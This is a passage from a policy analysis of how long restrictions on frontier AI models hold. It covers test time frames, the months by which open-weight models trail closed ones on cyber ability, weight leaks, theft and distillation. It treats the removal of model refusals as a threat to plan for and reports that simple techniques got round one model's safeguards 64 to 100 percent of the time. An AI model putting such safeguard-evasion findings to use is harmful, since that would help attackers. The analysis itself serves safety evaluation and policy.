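Removing hazardous knowledge before release doesn't guarantee that a model will resist tampering either, as *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues. Testers would still have to try to restore the missing ability.

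The safest approach is to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. Reviewers would then test the most capable altered version they can build and leave a margin for more capable versions that others might build later. A model that can't do serious harm even after its refusals are removed is a much better candidate for open release than one that could do serious harm but refuses to.

### How much fits into 30 days

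Under the US executive order, the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. That is long enough for some of these tests but far too short for others:

| Test | Time needed | Does it fit into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an existing cyber range | Probably days for ten attempts | Yes, if the range is ready |
| OpenAI's assessment of Astra | 25 days from the first warning to a conclusion | Only just, with the developer's own staff and full access |
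| Laboratory trial with novices | Eight weeks of sessions, after months of preparation | No |
| Tampering tests | Depends on the number and strength of the attacks | For a fixed set of attacks, but not for methods invented later |

The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of the researchers who ran it (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researcher argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such studies. Trials of whether AI helps experts design new weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to score.

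The post proposes running thorough human trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each new model in between. The trials would show how well the quick tests predict what people can really do. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model costs relatively little. Developers should prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building good filters can take months.

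Governments could prepare in the same way by keeping cyber ranges, test questions and trained staff ready before a developer submits a model. The 30 days should start only when the developer hands over the version it intends to release. If they start with an early version, reviewers may spend most of the period testing a model that the developer won't release.

METR's post acknowledges that the proposal for twice-yearly trials assumes a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A developer can do this when it serves the model itself, but not once the weights are published. A developer that wants to publish the weights could offer the model through its own servers while the slower tests continue, so users don't have to wait for the laboratory results.

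## Measurement: how long a restraint on AI holds

Keeping a model's weights private during slow tests delays attackers only until a rival publishes an equivalent model. Several groups now measure this replication lag, mostly by comparing closed models with open-weight ones.

### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first scored as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open-weight model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be clearly weaker than the model a government wants to restrict.

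The research organisation Epoch AI uses its own index and repeats the comparison for each day in its study period. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the closed frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months earlier. This lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

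These scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. By this generous test, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score must exceed the closed model's.

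### What the estimates show

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with those of older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been a cyber leader even when new, so V4-Pro probably lagged by more than seven months there.

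Two later estimates of how far behind GLM-5.3 is, which Z.AI published in August, disagree. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, matched it to closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research estimated a cyber lag of 5.7 months for open models in general, according to The Decoder.

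Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag in general capability at four to eight months, based on other groups' data.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
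| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Cyber, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's figures suggest that the cyber gap narrowed, while Epoch AI's suggest that the general gap widened slightly. Both could be right, but the choice of test for "caught up" alone changes Epoch AI's estimate by two months, so a one-month change means little.

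Open-weight models used to lag longer behind some advances. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, they took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up.

There is much less evidence on biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other fields. Its trends report found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and troubleshooting laboratory work. If the general lag of four to eight months applied, open-weight models would have matched those abilities by about August 2026, but that is only a guess. In the trial with novices, good written answers also didn't clearly lead to success in the laboratory.

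### Why the estimates may be wrong

Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, which makes a model look better than it is. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so Epoch AI thinks their makers do this more. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

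Private tests can instead underestimate open-weight models. Researchers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and bugs in the hosting can lower the scores. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup to them.

Unreleased models cause a different error. If a developer keeps its best model private for three months before announcing it, a lag measured from the release date omits those months and understates how long the developer had the capability before others did. The lag still measures how long outsiders have after the announcement before a rival matches the model, as long as no rival already has a private equivalent.

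The largest error may come from treating ability as a single number. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, but CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities weaker. The Decoder reports that in CAISI's evaluation, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent.

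Open-weight models can beat closed ones even on tests built from scratch, which should be hard to train for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the company A Security, which planted 14 flaws in newly built websites. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But the test didn't include the restricted closed models, and finding planted flaws in websites is only one part of hacking.

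A restraint should therefore be based on the measured lag between closed and open-weight models in the ability it covers. A government that wants to delay attacks on company networks learns very little from the lag in mathematics.

### Has anyone matched Mythos Preview?

Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had predicted that equally capable models were another 6 to 12 months away. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's website, that such models "have now arrived". The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos.

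Other results are less clear. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Barry's estimate would put it level with the models of January or February, before that model appeared. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

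Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if people think open-weight models are dangerous, but it is also one of the few organisations able to test both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. I think GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building individual attacks but was further behind at long operations across a network. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, which may explain the difference.

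Whether a model can do the harm in question matters more to defenders than whether it has fully caught up. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to write working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

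The usual lag may underestimate how long open-weight models would take to match a model that makes a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models kept following that trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would need 11 to 14 months to match it. GLM-5.3 suggests that followers can sometimes jump too, so a government shouldn't count on the extra seven months.

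### What a review can still decide

Suppose a developer restricts a capability at month 0 and somebody publishes an equivalent between months 4 and 7. The table shows what reviews at different dates could still change:

| Review | Time until an equivalent appears | What the parties can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 3 to 6 months | Who else needs early access and what defenders should repair first, though with little evidence from use |
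| Month 3 | 1 to 4 months | Whether to extend the restraint, and whether to admit many more defenders at once |
| Month 6 | 1 month at most, or up to 2 months too late | Whether the restraint still protects anyone, and whether publishing the weights would now add much danger |
| Month 24 | 17 to 20 months too late | What to do differently with later models |

If an equivalent is equally likely to become public on any date between months 4 and 7, there is a two in three chance that it is already public at month 6. The parties could then lift the restraint, or keep it to hinder the few attackers who can't run the equivalent, but they couldn't make the capability scarce again.

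The review also takes time. A 30-day review that starts at month 3 ends at month 4, the earliest likely date for an equivalent to appear. If defenders then need another month to get access and repair their systems, the review has to begin by month 2 for them to finish by that date. A fixed 24-month restraint would withhold the capability itself for only 4 to 7 months, until an equivalent appeared.

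The measured lags also lower the earlier estimate of how often a head start succeeds. That estimate assumed that defenders need about five months on average and attackers need a year, which gave a one-year head start about a 70 percent chance of success. If attackers need only five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, the chance falls to about 52 percent. Cutting the head start to six months lowers it only a little further, to about 47 percent, because most of the months removed come after attackers have found a substitute.

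A review at month 6 can still prevent harm if no equivalent model has appeared, or if the equivalent lacks the dangerous skill. If a rival's release can trigger an early review, the parties have to agree in advance on how to test whether the two models are equivalent. Otherwise each side will choose the benchmark that favors its case. The side that wants release, for example, will choose the one where the rival's model looks strongest.

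### One model, or the capability everywhere

Even a restraint that fully blocks access to one model can do little to slow the spread of its capabilities. When the US government's order took Fable 5 off the market in June, GLM-5.2 was already available to download. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the suspension raised doubts about relying on American AI and created an opening for Chinese rivals.

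The government's new framework may have the same limit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far.

Substitutes can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was much weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, which helps if failed attempts don't alert anyone.

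In a November test by the company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the hacking tasks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81 percent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a second-hand report in Russian. If the result holds up, the restraint was withholding a rather small advantage on those tasks.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone access at the same time, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers or a hosting company. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier's performance within a year. A capability might therefore reach well-equipped groups after 4 to 7 months and people with only a good home computer several months later. A restraint on one model may still slow these home users for a while.

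Defenders can use the substitutes too. Hugging Face, the online repository that OpenAI's models broke into in July, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. The same article quotes a critic who says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

### Leaks and theft

A restraint can also fail when someone copies the restricted model itself. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people had already downloaded them. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

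Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in a similar way in 2022. In January 2024 a version of an older Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The LLaMA and Mistral weights had already gone to people outside the company, and one careless or determined recipient was enough to make them public. Nobody knows what share of restricted releases leak, because there is no list of those that stayed secure.

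Theft by outsiders is harder to count. Bengio and colleagues noted a lack of confirmed public cases, but that is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft or might not announce it.

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, defined by the attackers that each should stop:

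1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest security level. A year later, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over an unrestricted one-gigabit-per-second connection. At one megabyte per second it takes nearly 12 days, which gives staff much more time to notice. Anthropic aimed these protections mainly at criminal groups and ordinary insiders and did not claim they would stop the most capable states.

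Developers publish few details that would let outsiders check their security, partly because the details would help attackers. Inspectors with security clearances could check it instead, as part of a joint review. Without inspections, a government that agrees to a two-year restraint on weights relies on the company's word that nobody can steal them during that time.

### Training a rival on a model's answers

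Distilling a model doesn't require access to its weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. In a small comparison, the new model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as OpenAI's. Berkeley researchers soon found that models trained this way copied the original's style much better than its knowledge or reasoning.

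The practice has grown since then. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting, by its own count, more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each could look like an ordinary busy customer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress.

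Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much worse at writing attacks than expected from its general ability. Distillation works best for skills that the distiller can query often, but public versions of Claude and OpenAI's models refuse many cyber requests.

A trusted access programme should make distillation harder, since it is hard to hide thousands of fake accounts among a few hundred known organisations. Restricting a model may therefore lengthen the lag as well as limit who can use it in the meantime. The effect is weaker if the public can use a version with safeguards, because distillers can still learn the model's general skills from it.

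### What could lengthen the lag

Limited computing power slows followers less than one might expect, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others can often get close to it with far less computing. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150.0.

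Restrictions on chips could still matter. Tom's Hardware reported in November that new US rules were stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and that Z.AI had allegedly delayed releases as a result. It put Nvidia's Rubin at 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion. Chinese developers can link more chips together, but that requires more factories, electricity and software work.

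The article suggests that chip controls and better defences against distillation could widen the lag of three to six months to as many as nine, but it gives no method for that estimate. It also compares index scores. The leading closed model was 18 points ahead of the leading Chinese model in November, twice the gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June. Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates the index, so the two gaps may not be directly comparable.

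The lag for open weights would also grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API, but Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after a short hold, under a licence with very few restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If more companies followed Alibaba, small criminal groups and small hospitals would wait longer for these capabilities. Alibaba would still have them, and the Chinese government might too.

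Some American officials and executives want the lead over China to be as large as possible before they slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without a clear answer, she argues, the need to get ahead first can justify postponing restraint forever.

For software flaws, a restraint may need to last as long as defenders take to repair them. In the head-start calculation, lengthening the attackers' average wait from five and a half months to nine raises the defenders' chance of success from about 52 to 63 percent. Cutting the defenders' average repair time from five months to two and a half raises it to about 69 percent, even if the attackers' wait stays at five and a half months.
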